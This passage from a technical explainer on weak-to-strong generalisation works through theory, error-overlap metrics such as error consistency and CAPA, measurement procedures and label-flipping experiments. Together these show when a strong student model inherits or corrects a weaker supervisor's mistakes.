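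The overlap between the two models, d_o, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. It is 0 when every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other, and it equals the smaller intrinsic dimension when one set contains the other.

The supervisor trains on n labels, each of which equals the truth plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². It fits them by least squares and then labels N new inputs, and the student fits those weak labels by least squares. Dong and colleagues assume that both models' features can express the truth almost exactly, with a leftover squared error far below σ². Nearly all of the supervisor's error therefore comes from noise in its n labels. For Gaussian features and n > d_w + 1, the expected squared error from this noise is

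supervisor: σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² [d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1).

Both are measured on the N new inputs. For a broader class of feature distributions, the student's formula is an upper bound, up to a constant.

The key step is that least squares projects the noise in the supervisor's predictions on the N inputs, a list of N numbers, onto the d_s-dimensional space spanned by the student's features. The part of the noise in the shared directions already lies in this space, so the projection leaves it unchanged however large N is, and the student learns it as it learns the signal. The rest of the noise is unrelated to the student's features. Projecting a random list of N numbers onto d_s dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction d_s/N of its squared length, so the contribution of this part shrinks as the number of weak labels grows.

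Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to tell the make of a car from a photograph. The student uses the logo and the supervisor uses the shape of the body. The supervisor's errors about body shapes are almost unrelated to logos, so they act like random label errors for the student, which averages them out.

Their simulations used d_s = 100 and d_w = 200, with overlaps of 10, 50 and 90. If n = 401, the supervisor's squared error is exactly σ², and the formula gives these errors for the student, in units of σ².

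| Overlap d_o | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited N | PGR at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.505 | 0.456 | 0.450 | 0.55 |

The PGR here uses squared error in place of accuracy, and with this many weak labels it is close to 1 − d_o/d_w. Going from 10,000 weak labels to an unlimited number removes about a sixth of the remaining error at the lowest overlap and about 1% at the highest. Fine-tuning the strong model directly on the 401 true labels would give an error of 0.333. At an overlap of 90, the student beats its supervisor, but a developer would get a lower error by fine-tuning on the true labels. The simulations showed the same ordering.

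The formula describes the effect of noise. For systematic error, the theorem guarantees only that the student's squared bias is no larger than the supervisor's plus the small approximation error of the student's own features. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise variance in their simulations to about the size of the models' approximation errors, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. When they added noise to the training labels for estimating people's ages from photographs, the student's relative gain rose.

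### Unequal groups in the data

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends the model to data where an irrelevant feature usually goes along with the label, such as images where cows mostly stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Core features describe the animal and determine the label, and group features describe whether the background is typical. Images with an atypical background are a minority, and their share is η_l in the supervisor's labelled data, η_u in the student's unlabelled data and η_t in the test data.

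The supervisor's features mix the animal with several background dimensions, and the student's mix it with as many or fewer. Liu and colleagues let the number of core features and both sample sizes grow in proportion, so that γ is the ratio of core features to labelled examples. Write p for one plus the number of background dimensions that the supervisor uses, and S for how widely the two groups are separated along them. If the two models have no background dimensions in common and unlabelled data are plentiful, the errors are

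supervisor: σ²γ [p + (η_t − η_l)² S]

student: σ²γ [1 + (η_u − η_l)² S].

With p = 3, S = 50, η_l = 0.4 and η_t = 0.5, the supervisor's bracket is 3.5. If the unlabelled data have the same minority share as the labelled data, 0.4, the student's bracket is 1. If the share is 0.1, the student's bracket is 5.5, and a student with unlimited weak labels and no overlap in background features does worse than its supervisor.

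Least squares makes the supervisor's errors about backgrounds roughly cancel over the mix of backgrounds in the labelled data. The student lacks those background dimensions, so it learns the supervisor's error averaged over the backgrounds in the unlabelled images. This average is close to zero if the mix is the same as in the labelled data, but if the mix differs, it is a consistent shift that the student learns as a property of the animals. When the models do share background dimensions, the student also inherits part of the noise along them, as in Dong and colleagues' formula.

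Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets with frozen pretrained models. When the supervisor had learned from data with few minority images, the student's gain was positive if the unlabelled data were equally imbalanced. The gain fell as the unlabelled data became more balanced, even though balancing might seem like a precaution against a biased supervisor. Retraining the student on its most confident examples, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels better, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with plain weak-to-strong training.

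Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labelled data, the supervisor in their theory would match the truth exactly, whatever the minority group's share. Group imbalance only makes the supervisor's sampling noise more harmful on test data with a different mix of groups.

### The Bayesian objection

Under Dong and colleagues' formula, the student cannot outperform the supervisor if its features include all of the supervisor's. For example, with d_w = 200, d_s = 300 and d_o = 200, the student's error equals the supervisor's for every N. Dong and colleagues expect stronger models to need fewer dimensions for a given task, in which case the student's features could not include all of the supervisor's. But one might also expect a stronger model to represent everything a weaker one does, including the sources of its errors.

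The objection is easiest to state for an ideal Bayesian student, which weighs every explanation of the labels by how well it predicts them. The labels could be true answers with random errors, or they could be whatever this particular supervisor would say. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of the questions, and the student's model of the supervisor predicts every label. Each label then multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by about 1.8 on average, and 1,000 labels multiply them by about 10^265. Even if the student's model of the supervisor predicted only 80% of the labels, 1,000 labels would multiply the odds by about 10^48. With enough labels, the student should conclude that its task is to imitate the supervisor, mistakes included. A stronger student should need fewer labels to conclude this because it can model the supervisor better. Lang and colleagues start from a similar expectation,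 that a powerful enough classifier should fit the supervisor's labels exactly.

One reply is that the size of these odds depends on the mistakes having a pattern. There are about 10^264 ways to choose which 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A student that treats them all as equally likely gains almost nothing from the one that fits, so it can't learn random mistakes. It can learn mistakes that follow a rule it already considers fairly likely. This reply is weak for a human supervisor, because a model pretrained on human text has seen many human mistakes and starts out giving the common ones a reasonable probability.

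A second reply is that developers don't train students to the Bayesian limit. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are both two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and fits the truth as well as that number allows, so none of its error comes from label noise. The student is infinitely wide, starts with an output of zero and learns the supervisor's predictions by gradient descent. If training runs to the end, the student reproduces the supervisor, including its mistakes. If training stops in time, the student can do much better than the supervisor, because it learns the simple components of a function first and the supervisor's mistakes lie largely in complicated ones.

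With the truth scaled to size 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 allows at best 0.01. For a target with a single degree of complexity, Oliveira and Paquette's formulas split the supervisor's error of 0.1 into 0.09 that varies with the random draw of its neurons and 0.01 that is the same for every draw. Early stopping can remove most of the 0.09 but none of the 0.01, which explains this limit. The formulas assume that the network's random features behave like Gaussian ones, which the paper's simulations support but it does not prove. The best stopping time also depends on how complicated the true function is, which a developer would not normally know. If a target mixes simple and complicated parts, those parts can need incompatible stopping times.

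A third reply is that a student could predict every one of the supervisor's labels and still represent, separately, which labels are wrong. This would not remove the problem, because training on weak labels rewards the student for giving the supervisor's answer even when that answer is wrong.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, the opposite of what the objection predicts, but those supervisors were small language models, not people. On a shared error, the student's own best answer and its prediction of the supervisor's answer are the same wrong answer. The item therefore provides no evidence about which of the two the student has learned to give, and the student gets it wrong either way.

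### Biases that the prior also holds

None of these theorems covers a supervisor whose systematic mistake the pretrained prior also makes. Dong and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' theorems treat the supervisor's error as sampling noise, which comes from the particular labelled examples the supervisor trained on. The student's prior existed before those examples were drawn, so the supervisor and the prior can make the same mistake by chance but not from a common cause. The independent case of the four-group calculation, the most favourable one there, describes this situation fairly well.

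In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse linear regression with stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model on one example at a time. They split the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on from the supervisor, and error from the student's own training. The student gains by filtering out the supervisor's noise, which moves it towards what the supervisor would have learned from unlimited data. Filtering does not help if the supervisor would still have been wrong with unlimited data.

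Lang and colleagues' theorem and the misfit bound allow systematic mistakes, but in both, as in the noise theorems, pretraining affects the student only through its features. In Dong and colleagues' model, the student's initial predictions would not change the final result, because least squares on enough weak labels overwrites any initial predictions its features can express. A prior makes a difference only if something, such as an anchor or early stopping, keeps the student from fitting the labels fully.

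Oliveira and Paquette's model shows how this works. Along each component of the function, a student that starts from a prior p and learns from a supervisor w has reached, after training time t,

(1 − a) w + a p, where a = e^(−ψt)

and ψ is the speed at which it learns that component. Early stopping is therefore an anchor that is strong on slow components and weak on fast ones. In their paper p is zero everywhere. The truth is also zero on the complicated components where the supervisor goes wrong, so the student's starting point happens to be right there and most of the supervisor's mistakes are correctable. If the student had started with the supervisor's mistakes on those components, it would have kept them at every stopping time.

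Anchoring can still reduce the student's error when the bias is shared, because it also shrinks the sampling noise. In this example, the student is again linear, with a squared-distance anchor of strength λ. The supervisor's error is a systematic part of size 1 plus noise with variance 1, and the student can represent all of it. The table gives the student's expected squared error.

| Anchor strength λ | Prior correct | Prior has the same bias |
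|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| Very large | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the error falls by almost half as the anchor gets stronger, but all of the reduction comes from the noise, and the shared bias stays at 1. A developer who saw the error drop from 2 to 1.25 might wrongly conclude that the prior was correcting the supervisor's mistaken beliefs. Retraining the supervisor on several fresh samples would separate noise from bias, because mistakes due to noise change between samples while systematic ones persist. Only the systematic mistakes can overlap with the prior's except by chance.

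## Measuring how far two models' mistakes overlap

In the worked calculation, the same two accuracies allowed very different overlaps, so a developer has to measure the overlap directly. With labelled test questions, they can count the shared mistakes. Researchers usually report a single score, which makes different pairs of models comparable, but every score in common use omits some information about the overlap.

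### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It can be computed without true labels, but it counts shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes. For example, if two models are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

Raw disagreement has the same problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares models on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard questions with up to ten options. Pairs of models with accuracies above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions, which the paper takes as evidence that models with similar scores make different mistakes. Two independent models at 80% accuracy would disagree on about 36% of ten-option questions, and two at 65% on about 56%. A 36% disagreement rate could therefore mean that the models' mistakes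 are independent or that they overlap heavily, depending on the accuracies.

### Agreement when both are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the two choose the same wrong answer. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would coincide 1/(k − 1) of the time on questions with k options, or a third of the time with four options. Where the number of options varies, the random rate is

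Σ p_k / (k − 1),

where p_k is the share of questions with k options. On a test with 3 to 10 options per question, mostly ten, Kim and colleagues put it at 0.127.

Random choice underestimates how often unrelated models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If every model that errs picks the three wrong options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two unrelated models give the same wrong answer on 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of the questions they both get wrong.

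The agreement rate also doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong. Two models that share a single misconception can have an agreement rate of 1 even if they are both wrong on only 1% of the questions. Multiplying the agreement rate by the share of questions both models get wrong gives the share on which they make the same error. If both models are wrong on 13% of four-option questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share an error on 7.8% of the test. On the other 5.2% they favour different wrong answers, and a blend of their probabilities may still favour the correct one. On yes-or-no questions the agreement rate is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer, so it can't be used to compare pairs of models.

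### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. A question counts as a match if both are right or both are wrong. The score compares the observed share of matches, c_obs, with the share that independent mistakes would produce, c_exp:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

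Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, applied to whether each model's answers are right or wrong. A score of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means both models get exactly the same questions right and wrong.

With accuracies of 0.70 and 0.80, c_exp is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If both models are wrong on 13% of the questions, both are right on 63%, so c_obs is 0.13 + 0.63 = 0.76 and κ is (0.76 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.37. The table gives the scores for the overlap cases in this calculation.

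| | Independent | Halfway | Nested | Accuracies swapped, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Raw agreement (yes-or-no questions) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Error consistency κ | 0 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of errors φ | 0 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Share of the supervisor's mistakes that the prior could correct | 80% | 57% | 33% | 0% |

Error consistency (κ) can't reach 1 here because the two models make different numbers of mistakes. On at least a tenth of the questions, one is right and the other wrong, so c_obs can't exceed 0.90 and κ can't exceed 0.28/0.38 = 0.74. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that only models with equal accuracies can reach 1, and proves that if one model is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Dividing κ by its maximum for the given accuracies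 gives 0.5 for the halfway case and 1 for the nested case.

Klein and colleagues also interpret κ by assuming that the prior copies the supervisor's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the questions and is independent on the rest. κ is then the share copied if the two accuracies are equal, and otherwise that share times a factor that depends on the accuracies. Their formula implies that in the table's halfway case, the prior copies a third of the supervisor's results and is 85% accurate on the rest. In the nested case, it copies two thirds and is always right on the rest.

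The last two columns of the table have the same κ because swapping the two models doesn't change the formula's result. But the prior could correct a third of the supervisor's mistakes in the nested case and none when the accuracies are swapped. Error consistency is therefore useful for studying anchoring only alongside the two accuracies.

Many papers report φ, the ordinary correlation between two models' errors. If b is the share of questions both get wrong and e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates,

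φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use correlations of this kind to convert a panel of n models into an equivalent number of independent models, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, a supervisor and a prior count as about 1.4 independent models in the halfway case and 1.1 in the nested case. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number describes statistical variance and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

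### CAPA

Error consistency counts two models as alike when both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong options, and it ignores confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to address both limitations. Its observed term is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities:

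c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options o. The chance term describes two independent models that have the same average probability on the correct answer, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With m options per question,

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1).

CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the two models' observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies. When there are two options and each model puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA equals error consistency.

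In the three-option question used earlier, the correct answer is C. The supervisor gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the prior gives them 10%, 50% and 40%, so the observed term is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.26. CAPA is a score for a whole test, so this example assumes a test with only this question. Both models put 0.40 on the correct answer, so the chance term is 0.16 + 0.36/2 = 0.34 and CAPA is (0.26 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = −0.12. If the prior had the same probabilities as the supervisor, the observed term would be 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.42, the chance term would still be 0.34, and CAPA would be 0.12.

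Both models are wrong in both versions, so error consistency can't distinguish the versions. CAPA can, and the difference matters for anchoring because averaging the two sources recovers the right answer only in the first version.

In the version with identical probabilities, CAPA is still only 0.12. Two answers sampled from a model that spreads its probability across several options often differ, so CAPA is low even when such a model is compared with itself. In a two-question example from Goel and colleagues, both models get the first question right and the second wrong. One puts 90% and 80% on its chosen answers, and the other puts 70% and 60%. Error consistency is 1, but CAPA is 0.21.

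A shared error is no easier to correct when the models are unsure, because the proof about penalty strength depends only on which answer each source ranks first. A low CAPA between two unsure models therefore doesn't mean that anchoring can correct much. Recomputing CAPA from the top answers alone, which Goel and colleagues also allow, shows how much of a low score comes from the models' uncertainty. In their data, base models had well-calibrated probabilities and instruction-tuned models were overconfident, so CAPA between a fine-tuned supervisor and a base model's prior partly reflects a difference in confidence.

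For preference judgments, Goel and colleagues recommend a rescaled formula when two models agree less than expected by chance, because the ordinary formula can't reach −1. They leave free-text answers to future work, so neither formula applies directly to outputs such as long programs.

### Measuring a real pair

The measurement starts with held-out questions that have trusted answers and resemble the questions the supervisor will label. The supervisor must not have trained on them, or it will probably make fewer mistakes on them than in the weak labels. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions and accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%, because the score becomes unstable when mistakes are rare.

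The developer runs the supervisor exactly as it will run when writing the weak labels, and stores its answers and probabilities. The developer then measures the strong model's prior in several ways: zero-shot prompts with different wordings and option orders, a few-shot prompt with correctly labelled examples, and a probe fitted to true labels on other questions. Goel and colleagues measured their students' starting accuracy by training a classifier head on the pretrained model.

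For each reading, the developer sorts the questions into the four groups of the worked calculation. On multiple-choice tests, the developer also splits the both-wrong group by whether the two models gave the same wrong answer. These counts give the shares C and H, which determine whether an anchor helps, so they are more useful than any score. Chance-adjusted scores are for comparing this pair of models with other pairs.

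It also helps to check which wrong answers the two models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies nine language models used as judges. On about half of the items that all nine got wrong, their wrong answer was "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label. A developer who knows how common each answer should be can partly correct a shared bias towards one answer, as Burns and colleagues do with the cut-off in their confidence loss.

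The share of questions that both models get wrong needs a confidence interval. If that share is 0.13 on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 1000), about 0.011, so a 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.15. With only 100 questions, the standard error is 0.034 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.20. That covers nearly the whole range from independent mistakes to fully nested ones, where one model's mistakes are all shared by the other.

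Error consistency has no equally simple formula, because c_exp is also an estimate. Geirhos and colleagues warn that many papers use a standard interval that is wrong. Klein and colleagues use a bootstrap. With 1,000 questions, this means drawing 1,000 with replacement, keeping both models' results for each question together, and recomputing κ. Repeating this many times and taking the middle 95% of the values gives the interval. In the halfway case, it would be roughly 0.30 to 0.43. With 400 questions, the intervals in Klein and colleagues' simulations were still about 0.2 wide.

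Measuring overlap with only one supervisor may also be misleading. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a different random part of the training data changed about 11% of a model's predictions on yes-or-no tasks. If accuracy stays at 70%, half of these changes go from wrong to right, so a second supervisor would correctly answer about 18% of the questions the first got wrong. The developer should therefore compare the prior with several supervisors, each trained on a fresh sample.

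### Predicting the supervisor's mistakes from the student's features

The four groups show which mistakes the prior shares, but not which ones the student can imitate. A linear probe on the student's activations can estimate that. For each labelled yes-or-no question, the developer codes yes as 1 and no as 0, then subtracts the true answer from the supervisor's. The result is 0 where the supervisor is right, 1 where it wrongly answers yes and −1 where it wrongly answers no. The developer fits the probe to these values on some of the questions and tests it on the rest. The share of the supervisor's squared error that the probe explains on the unseen questions estimates how much of that error a linear student could copy, which is the part that matters in Li and Cai's analysis.

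A simpler probe predicts only whether the supervisor is wrong, and it can succeed even when the student can't copy the mistakes. Suppose the supervisor guesses on questions with double negatives. Its wrong answers there are split evenly between yes and no, so the probe can learn that those labels are unreliable, but the labels don't consistently push the student towards either answer. The probe is useful for rejecting labels, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues' network does using the supervisor's own activations, but it can overstate how many mistakes the student will inherit.

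If a probe fails to predict the supervisor's mistakes, that is only weak evidence that the student can't imitate them. A supervisor with 70% accuracy makes only 300 mistakes on 1,000 questions, while the student may have thousands of activations, so the probe could miss a real pattern. Full fine-tuning can also change the student's features and let it fit mistakes that a probe on the original activations can't. A successful probe may have picked up something simple, such as question length or subject, so the developer should compare it with a probe trained only on those features. The student can still imitate such a pattern, but the developer can then remove it from the labels more easily.

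Together, the two tests estimate where a labelled question falls in the earlier two-by-two table of remaining error. Comparing the supervisor's answer with the prior's gives the row, and the probe's prediction gives the column.

### What can pass for a shared misconception

Two unrelated models' mistakes will overlap more than chance predicts if some questions are harder for both. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The supervisor gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, the prior gets 95% and 65% right, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Their overall accuracies are 70% and 80%, so they would both be wrong on 6% of the questions if their mistakes were independent overall. Instead, they are both wrong on 9%, and κ is 0.16.

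The cause of the overlap doesn't affect the decision to anchor, but it matters when choosing another remedy. For example, pretraining the student on different text might remove a common misconception but wouldn't make a hard question easier.

Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many other models answer it correctly, then compare models on questions of similar difficulty. When Goel and colleagues did this, similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the error correlations of leading models for each item's difficulty for weaker models. The average correlation stayed at about 0.47 on one preference dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) examines images that either every model or no model classifies correctly, and argues that these extremes hide differences between models. Adjusting for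 difficulty can also discard overlap that the developer wants to measure, because questions look hard when every model has learned the same misconception about them.

Wrong answer keys matter more when the models are accurate, because a question with a wrong key looks like a shared error if both models answer it correctly. Suppose two models are 95% and 97% accurate and make independent mistakes, but 3% of the yes-or-no questions have the wrong key. The test then marks both models wrong on 2.9% of the questions, although both are really wrong on only about 0.15%, and κ comes out at 0.39, higher than in the halfway case. The effect is small at lower accuracies. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed between 1% and 10% of the reference labels for ten judges with an average accuracy of about 63%, the average correlation changed only from 0.208 to 0.226, which is about what we would expect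 from the same arithmetic.

Researchers also use models' agreement on an answer marked wrong to find errors in the answer key, so key errors are easy to confuse with mistakes the models share. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fits a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to the results of reward models. Of the items this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the other items. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious science questions: one had independent evidence of a wrong key, one was judged ambiguous, and one repeated a wrong option. The paper notes that when several models agree against the key, they may have the same gap in their knowledge.

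*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) takes questions that two models both miss and asks a GPT model to answer them independently. This is quick, but the GPT model may have learned the same misconception. The shared error then looks like a mistake in the answer key, and a cleaning step deletes it. Human experts are a better check. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) mentions an effort in which 14 experts re-annotated part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A developer with limited expert time should start with the questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, and also check a random sample of the others so that the corrections don't all shift the measured overlap in the same direction.

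Because the prior's answers depend on the prompt, the developer also has to decide which prompt to use when measuring overlap. For a KL anchor, it should be the exact format used for training, because the penalty holds the student to the frozen model's probabilities in that format. If another prompt brings out the right answer, the frozen model has knowledge that the anchor doesn't use, and changing the format may make the shared error correctable. If every prompt gives the same wrong answer, that is stronger evidence that the prior shares the mistake. A developer who picks the prompt with the least overlap should measure it again on fresh questions, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low.

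### Without ground truth

Overlap between two models' mistakes is hardest to measure on tasks where nobody has reliable answers, which is where weak supervision is most useful. Raw agreement and CAPA's observed term can be computed without labels. The chance terms need labels only to estimate each model's accuracy or its average probability on the correct answer. The agreement rate when both models are wrong needs a label for every question.

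On yes-or-no questions, the two error rates and raw agreement A determine the both-wrong rate:

b = (A + e₁ + e₂ − 1) / 2.

With an agreement of 0.76, the share of questions both models get wrong, b, is 0.13 if their accuracies are 70% and 80%, but 0.03 if they are 80% and 90%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) starts from this uncertainty. It finds every set of results that is logically consistent with the judges' answers and computes the error correlation for each, which gives a range of possible correlations. Adding unlabelled questions can't show which one is correct.

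Using unlabelled questions doesn't greatly reduce the number of labels needed either. With the halfway overlap, a developer could measure agreement on an unlimited number of unlabelled questions and use all 1,000 labels on questions where the two models agree, the only ones that can contain shared errors. This would lower the standard error of b only from 0.0106 to 0.0091, because labels are still needed to find out how often the two models agree on a mistake.

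Latent-class methods estimate error rates without labels. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats the true answer as hidden and estimates each source's error rates from the pattern of answers. As Hossain and colleagues note, this kind of aggregation assumes that the sources err independently given the true answer. That assumption makes the problem solvable with three sources answering yes-or-no questions. Their eight possible patterns of answers give seven independent frequencies, enough to estimate the seven unknowns: the share of questions whose true answer is yes, and two error rates for each source. If two sources can also make mistakes together, there is at least one more unknown, and the seven frequencies can't determine them all.

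When the assumption fails, the method can be badly wrong. Suppose a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a prior with 80% accuracy have the halfway overlap, and a third source with 75% accuracy errs independently of both. Assume also that yes and no are equally common and equally error-prone. The supervisor and the prior then agree on 76% of the questions, the supervisor and the third source on 60%, and the prior and the third source on 65%. A latent-class fit would estimate accuracies of 79% for the supervisor, 94% for the prior and 67% for the third source. It would also estimate that the supervisor and the prior are both wrong on about 1% of the questions, when the true figure is 13%, because it counts their shared mistakes as evidence that they are right. A developer who trusted these estimates would anchor strongly to a prior that was much less accurate than it seemed.

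A developer can measure the overlap on questions that someone can check, such as sums, programs with tests, or claims that a document settles. This gives a sound estimate for those questions, but the overlap may be different on questions nobody can check. Errors that are easy to check may also be easy to correct in the pretraining text, in which case the measured overlap would be smaller than the overlap on uncheckable questions. Measuring the overlap at several levels of difficulty can reveal a trend, but extending that trend to uncheckable questions is a guess. The models' pretraining text may also have included the checkable questions and their answers.

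Researchers can plant errors to test whether a measure detects a known kind of failure. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 pairs of replies to imitate a group of judges failing together. At 20%, the average correlation between the ten judges' votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent. Yet a three-quarters majority was right on only 79% of the pairs it decided, compared with 90% when 5% of the answers were reversed. The vote correlation was a poor warning of this failure. Hossain and colleagues stress that the experiment doesn't show how often such failures occur naturally.

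Where the developer plants the error also matters when testing anchoring. If the error appears only in the weak labels, the student's pretrained prior usually won't contain it, so the test measures how well anchoring removes correctable errors. To simulate a shared error, the developer has to teach the student the same falsehood before training it on the weak labels.

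## Experiments that change which labels are wrong

An experimenter can separate the pattern of a supervisor's mistakes from their number by fixing the number of wrong labels, changing which ones are wrong, and training the same student on each version. Burns and colleagues did this in several ways in their 2023 study, which still provides most of the direct evidence on error patterns in weak-to-strong training. Their experiments mainly vary how easily the student can imitate the mistakes. Whether the student's pretrained prior makes the same mistakes is a separate variable, which they controlled only indirectly, if at all.

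### Mistakes the student can copy exactly

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment on SciQ, a set of simple science questions. They recorded the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on every item. Each supervisor was a linear probe on only the first k activations, and the student was a linear probe on all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations zero weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and then labeled each of the other 13,000 items yes or no, and the student learned from the supervisors' labels.

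The students did not improve substantially on their supervisors. On the test set, they agreed with the supervisor on a much larger share of items than the supervisor got right, so they had learned many of its mistakes. Agreement was below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights. For squared loss, perfect imitation of the supervisor is the zero-misfit case of the misfit bound, in which the student does not improve on its supervisor.

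Another set of labels had the same accuracy, but its errors came from flipping true answers at random. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels. Suppose 30% of the labels are flipped. Among questions that look alike to the student, about 70% of the labels are still right, so the student fits them best by giving the true answer a probability of about 70%. Its more likely answer is then the correct one. At higher flip rates, the student needs more questions to learn which answer most labels support, but that answer is still correct as long as the rate is below 50%.

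In a mixed version, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the 300-activation probe's labels. The student recovered to about the probe's accuracy before the flips. A student can get a respectable PGR this way without correcting any of the probe's own mistakes. For example, if the probe is 75% accurate and the experimenter flips a random fifth of its labels, the labels are 65% accurate. With a ceiling of 85%, a student that gets back to 75% has a PGR of 0.5.

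As in the theorems, pretraining affects the student here only through its features. A probe doesn't start from the model's zero-shot answers, and the penalty on its weights pulls it towards the same probability for every item rather than towards those answers. In other tests, Burns and colleagues found that probes and full fine-tuning gave qualitatively similar results, so the effect of imitability probably carries over to fine-tuning, where the prior does matter.

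### Six label sets with equal accuracy

For full fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues compared the weak supervisor's labels with five other sets, each made by flipping as many of the dataset's true labels as the supervisor got wrong. They flipped labels at random in one set, for the longest examples (by number of characters) in another, and for the shortest in a third. For the last two, they used the strong ceiling, which is the same large model trained on true labels. They flipped the examples on which it was least confident in one set and those on which it was most confidently right in the other.

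All six sets of labels had the same accuracy, but the students' PGR varied widely between them. On three datasets, Burns and colleagues also tracked how often the student agreed with the supervisor during training. With the real supervisor's labels, the student often generalised well at first and then learned the supervisor's errors, as in reward modelling. When the longest examples had the wrong labels, the student started fitting the errors much sooner. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the signal in the labels and not the errors.

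The two sets based on the ceiling's confidence come closest to varying the prior. The pretrained model probably already answers the ceiling's most confident questions correctly, so most of the flips there are correctable errors. On the ceiling's least confident questions the prior is probably near chance, and a good share of the flips match its mistakes. If the prior is right on 97% of the first group and 55% of the second, it could correct those same shares of the wrong labels in each. These figures are guesses, because the ceiling was trained on true labels and the prior wasn't. The ceiling can be confident on a question because fine-tuning corrected a mistake in the prior.

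The two sets also differ in how easy the errors are to learn. Flipping the labels on the clearest cases teaches the student to answer backwards when it is sure, a rule it can follow using its own confidence. Wrong labels on unclear cases may look more like noise. A difference in PGR between the two sets would reflect both this difference and how much the errors overlap with the student's own.

Real supervisors tend to be wrong on hard questions, so the student sees wrong labels on those questions and also lacks correct ones to learn from. Burns and colleagues isolated the second effect by training only on easy examples with true labels. In chess, they fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300 and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, accuracy generally rose as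 they included harder training examples. Deleting a supervisor's wrong labels on hard questions would therefore still leave some of the damage.

### The weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme test of imitation, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with the weak model's verdict, for example "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could match its training labels just by repeating the verdict.

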